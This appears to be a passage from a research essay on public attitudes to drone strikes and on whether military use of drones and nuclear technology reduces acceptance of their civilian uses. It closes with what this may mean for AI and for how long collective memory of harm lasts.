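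Shah did the interviews in 2015 in North Waziristan, the district that the CIA struck most often. He spoke to 147 adults, including tribal elders, lawyers, reporters, businessmen and local party leaders. He wrote in Dawn in 2016 that 79% endorsed the drones, 64% believed that strikes hit militants accurately and 56% believed that they seldom killed anyone else. Fewer than 15% agreed that families took up arms to avenge relatives killed by drones. Nearly a quarter mentioned psychological harm. Shah argued that people supported drones because they compared them with the alternatives. The Pakistani army's ground and air offensives destroyed more homes and lives, and the Taliban had murdered hundreds of tribal leaders.

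Two years before the longer study appeared, Tahir and Ahmad, two doctoral researchers who had also done interviews in the region, criticized Shah's 2016 article. They pointed out that his sample was not representative, so his percentages could not describe North Waziristan as a whole. Elders, lawyers and party officials were likely targets of the Taliban, which gave them more reason than most to welcome strikes on the group.

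They also accused him of misusing a representative survey from 2011. Shah had written that support for the strikes was higher in North Waziristan than in any other FATA district. This was true, but support there was 16.3%, and nearly all of it came from people who thought strikes were "sometimes justified" if they were well targeted and civilian deaths were limited. In the same district 58% said that strikes were never justified, as did 71% in neighbouring South Waziristan. Shah's article gave the figure for FATA as a whole, 63%, but not the district figures.

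Tahir and Ahmad's most important objection is that majority opinion can't show whether blowback happens. Militants were always a tiny minority, and a few hundred recruits could replace their losses. Suppose a district has 200,000 adults and 79% of them endorse the strikes, leaving 42,000 who don't. If one in a hundred of those 42,000 joined the militants because of a strike, the militants would gain 420 fighters, and a survey of 147 people would probably not include any of them. Tahir and Ahmad add that people who support drones may change their minds if one kills a relative.

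The representative survey is better evidence of opinion than Shah's interviews, and it shows more opposition than support in the place where he found 79% in favour. Both sources are imperfect, since people in a district with both militants and soldiers had good reason to be careful about what they told a stranger. There is some agreement that opposition was milder near the strikes than elsewhere. ISPU, an American research institute, compared polls and found that 76% of people in FATA opposed the strikes, while 97% of Pakistanis outside it called them a bad thing. Only 48% in FATA thought the strikes killed civilians, compared with 89% outside. If the figures for the rest of Pakistan come from Pew, they leave out everyone who had not heard of the strikes, and the real gap was smaller.

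In his later study, Shah examined trial testimony from terrorists convicted in the United States, which the criticism did not address. He found little to suggest that drone strikes were the main cause of their militancy, but strikes could still have been one cause among several. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010, named drone strikes in court as one of his reasons.

### Did the strikes lead to more attacks?

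*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) measured militant violence rather than public opinion, comparing periods with and without strikes in the tribal areas from 2007 to 2011. Strikes were associated with fewer and less lethal militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. This is evidence against the idea that blowback outweighed the damage to militant groups in the short run. The study did not measure whether people grew angrier, and Johnston and Sarbahi acknowledged that their data could not show whether recruitment increased.

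Such comparisons can mislead because the CIA did not time its strikes at random. If it struck when militants were gathering for an attack, strikes would seem to cause violence that was coming anyway. If it struck when it had unusually good intelligence, they might seem to prevent violence. Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the Wind*, tried to avoid this problem by using wind data. Drones fly badly in strong wind, while roadside bombs work in any weather, so wind changes the number of strikes for reasons unrelated to the militants' plans. They found that strikes between 2006 and 2016 led to more terrorist attacks in the following days and weeks. They also found more anti-American protests, more hostile newspaper coverage and more online searches for radical material after strikes. The method works only if wind has no other effect on terrorism, but it handles the timing problem better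 than a plain comparison.

A rise in militant attacks after a drone strike does not necessarily show that the strike turned people against the United States. In *The Wane of Command* (2021), Anouk Rigterink compared drone strikes in Pakistan that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed one. Whether a missile hits its target is partly luck, so the groups should otherwise have been similar. In three of the six months after a strike, groups that lost their leader carried out about 48% to 70% more attacks than groups whose leader survived. Rigterink attributes the increase to new leaders being unable to control their fighters.

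Research on other wars, summarised in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018), gives some support to the idea that civilian deaths strengthen militants. In Vietnam, militants gained influence in areas that American aircraft had bombed. In Iraq, accidental killings of civilians by American forces led to more militant violence where the government was weakest. In Afghanistan, support for the American-led coalition fell in villages where its forces had harmed civilians. Only the Afghan finding is about opinion. All three conflicts involved troops and piloted aircraft, so harm to civilians seems to matter whatever weapon causes it.

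### Voters in the countries that attack

Most Americans supported the strikes, but the level of support depended on what the pollster asked. In February 2012, a Washington Post poll found 83% in favour of using drones "against terrorist suspects overseas". A few weeks later, Pew found 62% approval. Pew asked about missile strikes in particular countries, while the Post mentioned only terrorist suspects and named no country. Opinion rarely moves 21 points in weeks, so the difference in wording is a more likely explanation than the significant decline Zenko described.

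*Flying under the Radar* (2014), by Sarah Kreps, tested how the wording of poll questions affects support for drone strikes. Most polls had been worded as if strikes hit only militants, which critics disputed. In an experiment, Kreps told some Americans that strikes might break either of two rules in the law of war. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Both kinds of information reduced support by about the same amount, while information about military effectiveness had no effect. The usual polls had therefore overstated how many Americans would support strikes as critics described them.

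Americans continued to support drone strikes despite condemnation abroad. In May 2015, 58% approved of the strikes and 35% disapproved, although 31% were very concerned that they could lead extremists to retaliate, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans support US drone strikes, survey says*. Boddery and Klein (2021) found that successful strikes could even raise a president's approval rating.

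Walsh and Schulzke explain why drones might make voters more willing to go to war. Public support for a war tends to fall as soldiers die, but a drone's pilot may sit thousands of miles away, out of danger. Drones' precise weapons and long periods of surveillance should also reduce civilian deaths. In theory, states fight when they expect to gain more from force than they lose, so a way of fighting that reduces losses makes war more attractive. Nuclear weapons may have prevented wars by making them ruinous, and drones could encourage wars by making them less destructive.

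Walsh and Schulzke tested American opinion by giving people invented news reports about terrorist bases in Yemen. Support for attacking the bases was higher when the plan used drones than when it used paratroopers. They took this as evidence that people want to avoid military deaths. But the drone report also reminded readers that no American personnel would be at risk, so the experiment could not show whether the drones or the reminder raised support.

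*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) reports surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022. Respondents read a story in which al Qaeda had tried to bomb an airliner from their own country, which now planned to strike back. They rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should). The average was 3.77 for paratroopers, 4.00 for drones and 4.06 for drones with a reminder that no soldiers would be at risk. The preference for drones was small and came mainly from Poland and one of the two Italian samples. In Germany, the difference was not significant.

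The reminder did make people think their own soldiers were less likely to die. On another scale from 1 to 7, they rated that likelihood at 5.07 with paratroopers, 3.99 with drones, and 3.46 with drones and the reminder. Yet support was almost the same in the last two groups. The researchers suggest that fear of military deaths may matter less in Europe than in the United States after Vietnam. People may also have already understood the main advantage of drones, so the reminder added little.

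Information about victims had a larger effect. Some respondents read that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and others read that the targets behaved like terrorists but might not be confirmed as terrorists. Both groups were less supportive than people who read only about drones and the safety of soldiers. The effects were 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. The paper also describes the first effect as a fall of more than one point, which is too large for the effect size it gives. Half a point is about twice the advantage drones had over paratroopers, so a credible report of civilian deaths could cancel that advantage.

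Opposition in allied countries had little effect on what their governments did. Zenko noted in 2012 that leaders whose citizens opposed the strikes either allowed the drones to use their air bases or avoided raising the subject at the United Nations. Italy has officially let the United States launch drones from the Sigonella air base in Sicily since 2016, provided they fly only defensive missions.

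### The strike, the state and the machine

Pew's question combined an American decision, a missile strike, a pilotless aircraft and a foreign country. Respondents could answer "disapprove" because they thought the strikes might kill children, that the United States had no right to attack Pakistan, or that killing by remote control was wrong. Pew could have isolated the last reason by asking half of the respondents about the same strikes from piloted aircraft, but it did not do this in any of the three years.

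Written comments suggest that the drones themselves were seldom people's main complaint. YouGov, a polling company, collected comments from online respondents in Pakistan. One wrote that nobody had the right to intervene in another country unless its government asked, and another wondered whether Americans would let Russia carry out drone attacks in the United States. A third objected to the deaths of women and children. The first two would presumably have been just as angry about a bomber with a crew. These few published comments are only illustrations, and people who answer online surveys in Pakistan are richer and better educated than most Pakistanis.

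Andrew Kohut, Pew's president at the time, also linked displeasure with the drone strikes to disappointment that Obama had not kept his promise to seek international approval for using force. Infonews.ca's *Survey finds growing US drone attacks on terror suspects unpopular*, which quoted him, went further and claimed that people were transferring their anger at invading armies to the drones, but it offered no measurement of this. If the claim is true, resentment of a state can spread to the weapons it uses.

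The few studies that compared drones with another way of attacking the same enemy found that people liked the drones slightly better. Americans, Poles and some Italians preferred them to paratroopers, and many of Shah's interviewees preferred them to the Pakistani army. As in the Boko Haram experiment, people with this preference may have wanted neither. We can also learn little about AI from these findings, because a human pilot controlled the drone in each case. The researchers didn't ask about civilian drones either.

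Germany is the closest example of one country's strikes damaging the reputation of armed drones in general. The German armed forces had only reconnaissance drones, and soldiers told parliamentarians that without armed ones they could only watch attacks on their comrades. Yet Alparone and colleagues recount that Germans associated armed drones so closely with American targeted killings that proposals to buy them caused years of controversy. In 2014 the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, felt it necessary to state that the government rejected extrajudicial killings. In 2020 Norbert Walter-Borjans, a leader of the Social Democrats, still warned that the line between defending soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was extremely thin. This was a debate among politicians, and nobody measured how many voters shared the association. Many objectors also had concerns about German and international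 law that would have applied even if the United States had never used armed drones.

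## Does military use of a technology reduce acceptance of its civilian uses?

The German controversy was about arming drones, but companies that hoped to sell drones to farmers, surveyors and delivery firms feared that strikes in places like Pakistan and Yemen would turn people against all drones. Researchers have studied this kind of spillover most closely for civilian drones and nuclear energy. There is little sign that people hold military strikes against civilian drones. Many people do connect nuclear energy with nuclear weapons, and experiments suggest that this connection affects their opinions. Yet in 2026 American support for nuclear energy equalled its highest level in a series of polls that began in 1983.

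### The attempt to rename the drone

Between 2009 and 2012 the European Commission held consultations on how to let civilian drones fly in ordinary airspace. *Domesticating the Drone* (Boucher, 2014) reports that participants openly discussed the benefits for armed forces. Experts at the first hearing argued that military sales alone could not cover the high cost of developing drones, so a civilian market would help pay for it.

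At a workshop in November 2011, some participants worried that citizens would be uneasy about civilian drones because they associated drones with soldiers and police. The European RPAS Steering Group, a body of officials and industry representatives, addressed this worry in a strategy published in June 2013. (RPAS stands for "remotely piloted aviation systems", the official term for drones.) The group believed that people pictured "killing machines", partly because of films, and proposed to "give to the citizens a different vision". This meant talking about popular uses such as search and rescue and playing down the military connection. Some in the industry also avoided the word "drone", and industry professionals in the United States tried to persuade journalists to stop using it.

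Boucher objected that the strategy's supporters welcomed the military benefits of civilian drones but did not want the public to discuss them. He thought this could backfire by increasing resistance. Such resistance to civilian drones would be a reaction to evasive officials and companies rather than to what military drones had done.

### What people think of civilian drones

In *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’*, Boucher (2015) examined whether people really pictured killing machines when they thought of drones, which nobody had checked before. He held three focus groups in Manchester and one in Milan in 2014, with about eight people in each. Participants did not know the subject until the session began, when the facilitator gave a short definition of civilian drones and asked for first impressions.

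The two news stories participants mentioned most often were an Amazon video of a drone delivering a parcel and a Euro 2016 football qualifier that officials abandoned after a drone carried a political flag over the pitch and the players fought over it. Participants also worried about privacy, burglars and stalkers. Across all four sessions, they mentioned military drones only three times at this stage. Two of those remarks were neutral, and in the third a man said other people opposed military drones.

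The definition described civilian drones as serving "non-military uses", which may have steered people away from discussing military drones. But the facilitator raised the military connection later in each session, and Boucher still concluded that people judged a civilian drone by who was flying it and why. About 30 people in two cities cannot represent Europe, but their responses show that the killing-machine image was not as universal as the industry assumed.

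Some of the British participants said they had already lost so much privacy to security cameras that drones would make little difference. Boucher calls this acquiescence. These people would probably tolerate drones, but they may not have thought anyone had a right to film them from the air.

PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested the industry's concern about terminology in a survey experiment. They recruited 576 Americans in late 2014 and another 301 in late 2015 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read one version of a short story about an organisation that was considering using drones. The researchers randomly varied five things:

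- the name of the machine ("drone", "aerial robot", "unmanned aerial vehicle" or "unmanned aerial system")
- its purpose (the environment, the economy or security)
- its user (the US government or a private company)
- how far computers controlled it (fully, partly or not at all)
- whether the story spoke of gaining benefits or preventing harm

Respondents then rated their support from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change in the story altered the average rating.

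| Change in the story | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| Security instead of the environment | −1.36 |
| The economy instead of the environment | −0.58 |
| A company instead of the government | −0.26 |
| Gaining benefits instead of preventing harm | −0.23 |
| Manual instead of partly autonomous control | −0.22 (could be chance) |
| Full instead of partly autonomous control | −0.04 (could be chance) |
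| "Unmanned aerial system" instead of "drone" | −0.18 (could be chance) |
| "Aerial robot" instead of "drone" | +0.09 (could be chance) |
| "Unmanned aerial vehicle" instead of "drone" | +0.04 (could be chance) |

Changing the name made no detectable difference. Given the margins of error, the word "drone" is unlikely to have reduced support by more than about 0.4 points compared with any of the alternatives. The main effects did not change significantly between the two years. With the features of the story held constant, people who rated the user's trustworthiness one standard deviation above average were about half a point more supportive than people who gave an average rating.

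This result shows that renaming drones is a waste of effort, but it doesn't rule out that military use has reduced acceptance of civilian drones. All respondents read a brief definition of the technology, and 92% of those whose version used the word "drone" said they had heard of drones. Someone who reads about a remotely controlled "aerial robot" will probably recognise it as a drone. If the strikes in Pakistan had damaged the technology's reputation, all four groups would have been equally reluctant and the experiment would have found no difference between them. To detect that kind of damage, the researchers could have reminded half of the respondents of military strikes before asking about civilian drones.

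The strong effect of purpose is not evidence that military use reduces acceptance of civilian drones either, because none of the stories mentioned armed forces. In the security stories, drones looked for crime on American soil, and about 39% of respondents supported this use. Roughly 70% supported the environmental use, in which drones took water samples. Respondents may simply have preferred water testing to surveillance.

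Autonomy had no clear effect even when the purpose was security. Yet in the Boko Haram experiment, only 7% of the control group chose the drone whose computer selected the target. The two studies asked different questions, but they suggest that people object much more to a computer deciding whom to kill than to a computer flying an aircraft. That would limit how far objections to autonomous weapons spread to harmless autonomous machines.

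### Civilian drones after the invasion of Ukraine

A more recent study, *Harmonized Skies* (Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,998 people aged 18 to 65 in six European countries in April and May 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents rated their attitude to civilian drones from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

| Country | Average attitude to civilian drones |
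|---|---|
| Poland | 5.64 |
| Spain | 5.46 |
| Czech Republic | 4.84 |
| Germany | 4.68 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 |
| Austria | 4.54 |

All six averages were on the positive side of the scale. Poland borders Ukraine, but Poles had the most favourable attitude and the fewest concerns. Drones may have gained prestige in Poland by helping to defend Ukraine, but Spain is far from the war and scored almost as high. The researchers also had no comparable figures from before the invasion, so Poles may have liked drones all along.

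The European respondents also judged drones by their purpose. Public uses such as disaster management, research and medical transport averaged 5.62, while private and commercial uses such as parcel delivery and advertising averaged 4.53. The greatest concerns were invasion of privacy and criminal misuse. When respondents described their worries in their own words, "privacy" was the most common concern in every country. Words such as "spy", "fall" and "crash" were also common, but no word for war or weapons was among the top five in any country.

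As in the focus groups, respondents had first read that the survey was about civilian drones, so they had little reason to mention weapons. They also answered before years of footage from Ukraine had shown small multirotor drones, much like those in the survey, chasing individual soldiers. The results show that Europeans could think well of civilian drones during a war in which both sides used military ones, but not whether that opinion changed in the following years.

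### Do views of nuclear weapons affect views of nuclear energy?

Nuclear energy has a much closer connection with war. The first nuclear reactors made material for bombs, and governments developed both technologies in secret. Opponents have often used this history, including in a well-known line that describes nuclear energy as "born in war, and first revealed to the world in horror". *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a review of 50 years of research on public opinion, quotes this line and cites a 2015 study in which "war" and "bomb" were among people's most common first associations with nuclear energy. The review was written for the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation that favours nuclear energy.

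People can associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons without this affecting whether they want a power station. Baron and Herzog therefore ran two survey experiments in the United States, reported in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2020). The first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 people, confirmed that attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology are related. This could have explanations other than one attitude influencing the other, such as trust in the government that oversees both technologies.

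In their second experiment, with 1,003 participants, Baron and Herzog tested whether persuasive information about nuclear weapons changed opinion of nuclear energy, and vice versa. It did, and they concluded that attitudes to nuclear weapons may drive attitudes to nuclear energy. This comes closer to demonstrating spillover than anything in the research on drones, because people received the information before their opinions changed. However, the researchers described the experiment as exploratory, so the result is tentative.

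It is also hard to know why the information had this effect. If people become less favourable to nuclear power stations after reading about the cancers caused by nuclear tests, they may have transferred their disapproval of weapons to energy, which would be a spillover from one attitude to the other. They may also have learned that radiation is more dangerous than they thought. That would not be a spillover, because it is a reason to worry about reactors whatever they think of weapons.

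Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, examined this problem for political opinions in general. "Dynamic constraint" means that a change in one opinion causes a change in a related one. Of the 17 causal models they listed in which a message changes two opinions, only 8 involve dynamic constraint. In the others, the message affects the second opinion another way, such as by changing a person's general ideology. In experiments on ordinary people and political elites, they found that changing one attitude need not change related attitudes, even among people whose opinions usually go together.

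Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, replied that Coppock and Green's models underestimated what an experiment can show. In a further experiment with several stages, Baron again found that messages about either nuclear technology could affect attitudes to the other. So the effect has appeared more than once, and the disagreement is mainly about its cause. Coppock and Green's results are still a reason not to assume the same effect for every pair of technologies. People may connect nuclear weapons and nuclear energy unusually closely because the two share a name and the hazard of radiation.

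Opponents of nuclear energy complain most about hazards other than weapons. In a 2016 poll by the University of Texas, they most often named radiation in their community and the storage of waste as their greatest concern, ahead of a meltdown. According to Innovation News Network, worry about spent fuel being diverted to make weapons is a weaker predictor of opposition than other concerns. People can also fear nuclear war without fearing power stations. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, 45.5% of respondents thought a nuclear war in their lifetime very likely and 79.7% were not afraid that nuclear power stations could harm their health, so at least a quarter held both views.

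### American support since the 1970s

The bomb does not seem to have determined what Americans thought of nuclear energy. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that 70–80% supported it until about 1977, more than 30 years after Hiroshima and through some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Support then collapsed, falling below 40% in some surveys in the mid-to-late 1980s. It recovered to around half in the early 1990s, and in 2019 Gallup and Pew both found Americans evenly divided, with 49% on each side.

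The newest figures are much higher. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found in May 2026 that 77% of 1,016 Americans favoured nuclear energy and 23% opposed it. That equalled the record set in 2024. In between, support dipped to 72%, according to the *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025). When this series of polls began in 1983, the public was about evenly split.

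The 77% figure warrants caution. Ann Bisconti, who runs the polling company, states in *Changing public attitudes toward nuclear energy* that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's main advocacy organisation in the United States, sponsored her polling programme for 34 years. She also asks about nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity", and de Kirby and Nordhaus note that mentioning electricity reliably increases support. It may remind people of a benefit or stop them from thinking of weapons. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gallup has obtained very different results with the same question.

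Other pollsters have also found a rise. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change, but nuclear support is up* (2024) reports a survey by the academics Jon Krosnick and Bo MacInnis, who found that significantly more Americans considered nuclear power a good way to generate electricity than in 2013. A year later, ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) reported near-record support in four surveys. Their detailed results sometimes differed widely, so the rise in support is more certain than its exact level. Despite this general support, Gallup found in 2026 that 53% of Americans opposed building a nuclear power station in their area.

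Support of 77% may not be a record, because Bisconti's series starts after the collapse of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Other surveys found 70–80% in favour before then, so it would be more accurate to say that nuclear energy has regained its earlier popularity.

Energy shortages seem to explain more of these changes than weapons do. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite Gupta and colleagues' analysis of nearly 50 years of polls, in which worries about energy security explained about as much of the variation in support for nuclear energy as the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima combined. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents called energy a serious problem. Among those who called it very serious, 44% strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20% of everyone else.

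Bisconti found support for nuclear energy above 75% in every year from 2021 to 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Surveys reveal public support for, but some concerns on, nuclear energy*. Support was this high even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived fears of nuclear war. This is only weak evidence against spillover from military to civilian uses, because the invasion also pushed up energy prices, which could have raised support for nuclear energy as much as the fear of war lowered it.

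None of this contradicts Baron and Herzog. If the association with weapons had always reduced support by ten points, support could still have risen from 50% to 77% as people worried more about energy. Without that association, it would have risen from 60% to 87%. A poll trend shows only changes, so it can't reveal a constant reduction. The experiments can, but they measure opinions just after people have read something persuasive.

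Opinions on nuclear energy are easy to change. In 2025 Bisconti showed respondents a single graph comparing the reliability of four energy sources. The share who strongly favoured nuclear energy rose from 29% to 44%, and opposition fell from 28% to 15%. Respondents had answered the same question earlier in the survey, so some may have changed their answer because they could see what the graph was meant to prove. In 2026, eight favourable statements raised strong support only from 30% to 33%. If one graph can change so many people's answers, it is less surprising that information about weapons can change some too, though either change may be temporary.

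### What makes a technology frightening?

Psychologists began to study this in the 1970s, with nuclear energy as one of their main examples. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that two characteristics accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, which is highest when people think a failure would kill many at once. The other was "unknownness", which is high for hazards that are new, complex and involuntary, and whose harm may be delayed and hard even for scientists to judge. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that nuclear energy had the highest combined score of any hazard in the study.

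Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's co-authors, used this to explain why public reaction can be out of proportion to the number of deaths. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people understand trains and do not see the crash as a warning. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but had enormous consequences for the industry, because people took it as a sign that experts did not control the technology and that worse could follow. Slovic called an event's significance as a warning its signal value.

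*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues, describes how such a signal spreads. Journalists, scientists, officials and campaigners choose which events to report and explain what they mean, which can make a risk seem larger or smaller. People may then stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand new laws, and the damage can spread from one company to its whole industry and then to other technologies. A spillover from military to civilian AI would be an example of this last stage.

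A technology can become stigmatised if its bad reputation persists and people come to shun the technology itself. Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic argued in *Technological Stigma* (1995) that stigma is most likely when people dread the hazard and cannot choose whether to face it, when some groups bear more of the harm than others, when nobody knows how far the harm could extend, and when those in charge seem incompetent or dishonest. They added that people see a stigmatised product or place as wrong or unnatural, as well as dangerous.

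In an experiment by Abdulla and colleagues, which de Kirby and Nordhaus describe, participants chose a mix of energy sources to reduce carbon emissions. One group saw the name and calculated risk of each source, while the other saw only the risks. Those who saw the names included 40% less nuclear power in their mix. Both groups saw the same risk figures, so the stigma must have come from something the name brought to mind that the figures did not cover, which could have been bombs, accidents or waste.

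PytlikZillig and colleagues gave the drone different names but never hid what it was. A test like Abdulla's would describe the cost, noise and safety of a delivery service to all respondents, but tell only half of them that it used drones. If that half liked the service less, drones would carry a stigma separate from their cost, noise and safety. Researchers would need a further experiment to find out whether the stigma came from military strikes.

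### How well does the theory fit?

Signal value helps explain why the strikes in Pakistan seem to have done so little to reduce acceptance of civilian drones. A missile strike is a deliberate act by a government, so it gives people no reason to expect that a drone carrying a parcel will malfunction or attack them. The drone at the football match was a stronger signal because anyone could buy a similar one and misuse it. People worry about spying for the same reason, since a civilian drone with a camera can easily do it.

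Nuclear energy is a less clear case. Weapons and power stations both involve radiation, so fallout from a bomb test is at least relevant to the dangers of a reactor. But accidents don't fully explain why support for nuclear energy fell. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that it was already falling before all three major accidents, including by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island. One historical analysis found that Chernobyl, by far the worst of the three, had no distinct effect on American opinion. Campaigners, rising construction costs and falling oil prices also contributed to the decline.

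The theory explains how stigma grows more fully than how it fades. Experience with a technology seems to reduce it. When researchers repeated Fischhoff's study in 2016, people still greatly dreaded nuclear energy, but they thought its risks were much better understood than people had in the 1970s. People who live near nuclear power stations also view nuclear energy more favourably than the general public does. In a 2022 survey, 86% of these neighbours would have accepted a small new reactor at the nearest station, compared with 70% of the US public in a 2026 survey that asked a similar question. Some neighbours work at the station, and people who fear reactors may avoid living near one, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

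Perceived benefits matter at least as much as perceived risks. People tend to play down the risks of things they want and the benefits of things they fear. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite a large meta-analysis in which perceived benefits and costs predicted acceptance of nuclear energy better than perceived risks did. The alternatives also matter. *Are Implicit Associations With Nuclear Energy Related to Policy Support?* (2014) reports that the automatic reactions of 704 Americans were less favorable to nuclear energy than to wind and natural gas, but more favorable to it than to coal.

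Some stigma can remain after opinion has recovered. In 2026, 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy, but only 58% thought that most people in their community did. Bisconti takes this gap as proof of lasting stigma, but people may instead have remembered older polls or louder opponents. In either case, supporters who expect their neighbours to disagree may keep quiet, and politicians may then underestimate support.

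### Is AI more like drones or nuclear energy?

Like drones, AI has many unrelated uses and many kinds of users, from hospitals to armies. People who distinguish rescue drones from strike drones could also distinguish software that finds tumours from software that finds military targets. The drone studies suggest that people would judge each use of AI by its purpose and by how much they trust the user.

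In other ways AI is closer to nuclear energy. AI is complex, even experts cannot fully explain its behaviour, and some people fear that it could cause a catastrophe. A military failure may also seem relevant to civilian life. If software mistakes a school for a military base, a patient may reasonably wonder whether similar software could mistake a harmless shadow on a scan for cancer. A drone strike does not raise a similar doubt about parcel delivery. Laboratory experiments could test whether people actually generalise in this way. The connection could be stronger when military and civilian users share a product, as they do with Claude. Nuclear warheads and household electricity do not come from the same supplier.

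The greatest difference between AI and drones or nuclear energy is that more than a billion people use AI. In the European survey, only 19% of respondents had flown a drone, and in Bisconti's survey, only 14% of Americans felt very well informed about nuclear energy. People who know a technology mainly from the news judge it mostly by what the news reports. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen its benefits and mistakes firsthand, so a report from a distant war should affect their opinion of AI less.

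This protection probably depends on having a choice. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that people accept far greater risks from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. If military use reduces acceptance of civilian AI, Starr's argument suggests that the effect will be greater in recruitment, policing and welfare decisions, where people don't choose whether AI is used, than for chatbots, which they choose to use. None of the drone or nuclear studies tested this.

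Frequent use of a technology is weak evidence that people consider it legitimate. Americans who opposed nuclear energy in the 1980s kept using electricity, since they could hardly tell which power station it came from. They expressed their opposition in polls, protests and disputes over new plants. People who come to see AI as a weapon might likewise keep using it at work while voting for politicians who promise to restrict it. Early popularity does not guarantee lasting support either, since nuclear energy lost its large majority within about ten years.

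## How long do people remember harm done with a technology?

The experiments on nuclear energy measured only immediate reactions. For a strike such as the one on Minab to do lasting damage to civilian AI, people would have to hold it against the technology for years. Past harms have varied in how long they affected people's behavior. Pakistani parents became less willing to vaccinate their children after a CIA deception came to light in 2011, but the effect was weaker among children born a year later. In Central Africa, colonial doctors injected people by force until the 1950s, and people in the areas they visited most are still less likely to accept vaccines and blood tests. People still remember Hiroshima after more than 80 years, but for most of that time the memory did not stop Japan from building nuclear power stations.

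### How groups remember

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued in the 1920s that people remember as members of groups. A family, a church or a nation gives its members occasions to recall an event and a shared idea of what it meant. He thought groups reshape the past to suit their present needs. *Reiterated Commemoration* (Saito, 2006) reviews the work of later sociologists who thought he had exaggerated how freely groups can do this. Once a group has built monuments, written schoolbooks and held ceremonies, it can't easily tell a different story. Barry Schwartz, one of these sociologists, argued that the earliest account of an event limits how later generations can reshape it.

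A collective memory therefore depends on more than what individuals remember. Thousands of people may recall an event vividly without their country having any shared account of it, if they keep quiet or nobody publishes what they say. The medium matters too, because a news magazine reaches far more people than an academic book.

Groups can also remember the same event differently. American leaders justified the bombing of Hiroshima as a way to save hundreds of thousands of soldiers, while the city's mayors presented it as a warning to all humanity. The bombings also affected more than 50,000 people who were not Japanese, many of them Korean, but Hiroshima's mayors did not mention them in the city's annual peace declaration until 1990.

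### How Hiroshima became a national memory

For almost nine years, the bombing of Hiroshima had only a small place in Japanese public life. Saito traced how this changed, using survivors' memoirs, newspapers, speeches and parliamentary records from 1945 to 1957. Newspapers denounced the bomb in the days after 6 August 1945, but in September the American occupation authorities banned reports of the damage. Most people elsewhere in Japan did not learn the extent of the destruction. Some members of parliament objected to special treatment for Hiroshima and Nagasaki because Tokyo had suffered three times as many casualties. Many survivors were too ill, poor or traumatised to speak in public.

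Hiroshima held a memorial ceremony in most years, but its officials avoided saying who was responsible. The mayor described the city's devastation without mentioning the Americans. One member of parliament repeatedly said "the atom bombs fell", as if the bombing had been a natural disaster. Saito attributes this partly to censorship and partly to the popularity of the American occupation. People went on speaking this way after the censorship ended, as Schwartz's argument would predict.

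In August 1952, a few months after the occupation ended, the magazine *Asahi Graph* published photographs of the two ruined cities and sold 520,000 copies in a day. Saito describes the main public response in these years as pity. Newspapers focused on young women with disfiguring scars, whom they called "A-bomb maidens", and celebrities helped raise money for the women's plastic surgery. People felt sorry for the victims but did not think the bomb concerned them personally.

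That changed in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout landed on the *Lucky Dragon 5*, a Japanese tuna boat about 70 miles away, and its catch went to markets all over Japan before anyone discovered that the fish was radioactive. People who had eaten tuna rushed to a Tokyo hospital to be examined. In a newspaper poll that May, 70% said they were afraid of exposure to radioactivity. All 46 prefectural assemblies passed resolutions against nuclear weapons, and a petition started that August gathered more than 30 million signatures within a year. Campaigners described Japan as "thrice victimized by nuclear bombs", counting Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the boat.

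In Saito's account, sympathy now replaced pity because people saw themselves as victims of the same kind of weapon. Attendance at the Hiroshima ceremony rose from a few thousand to about 20,000 that August, and national radio broadcast the moment of silence at 8:15, the time of the explosion. In 1957 the state began to provide medical care for survivors. Opposition to nuclear weapons had become part of Japanese identity. People could also more easily overlook the harm that Japan had done to other Asian countries during the war.

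Saito concludes that Hiroshima would not have become a national trauma without the fallout that hit the boat in 1954. This is hard to test, because the occupation had ended only two years earlier and survivors might have found a wider audience anyway. His documents also show what journalists, politicians and campaigners said rather than what most people felt. Still, the change was so sudden that the fallout must have contributed a lot to it. A memory can evidently grow stronger years after an event, when people start to fear that something similar could happen to them.

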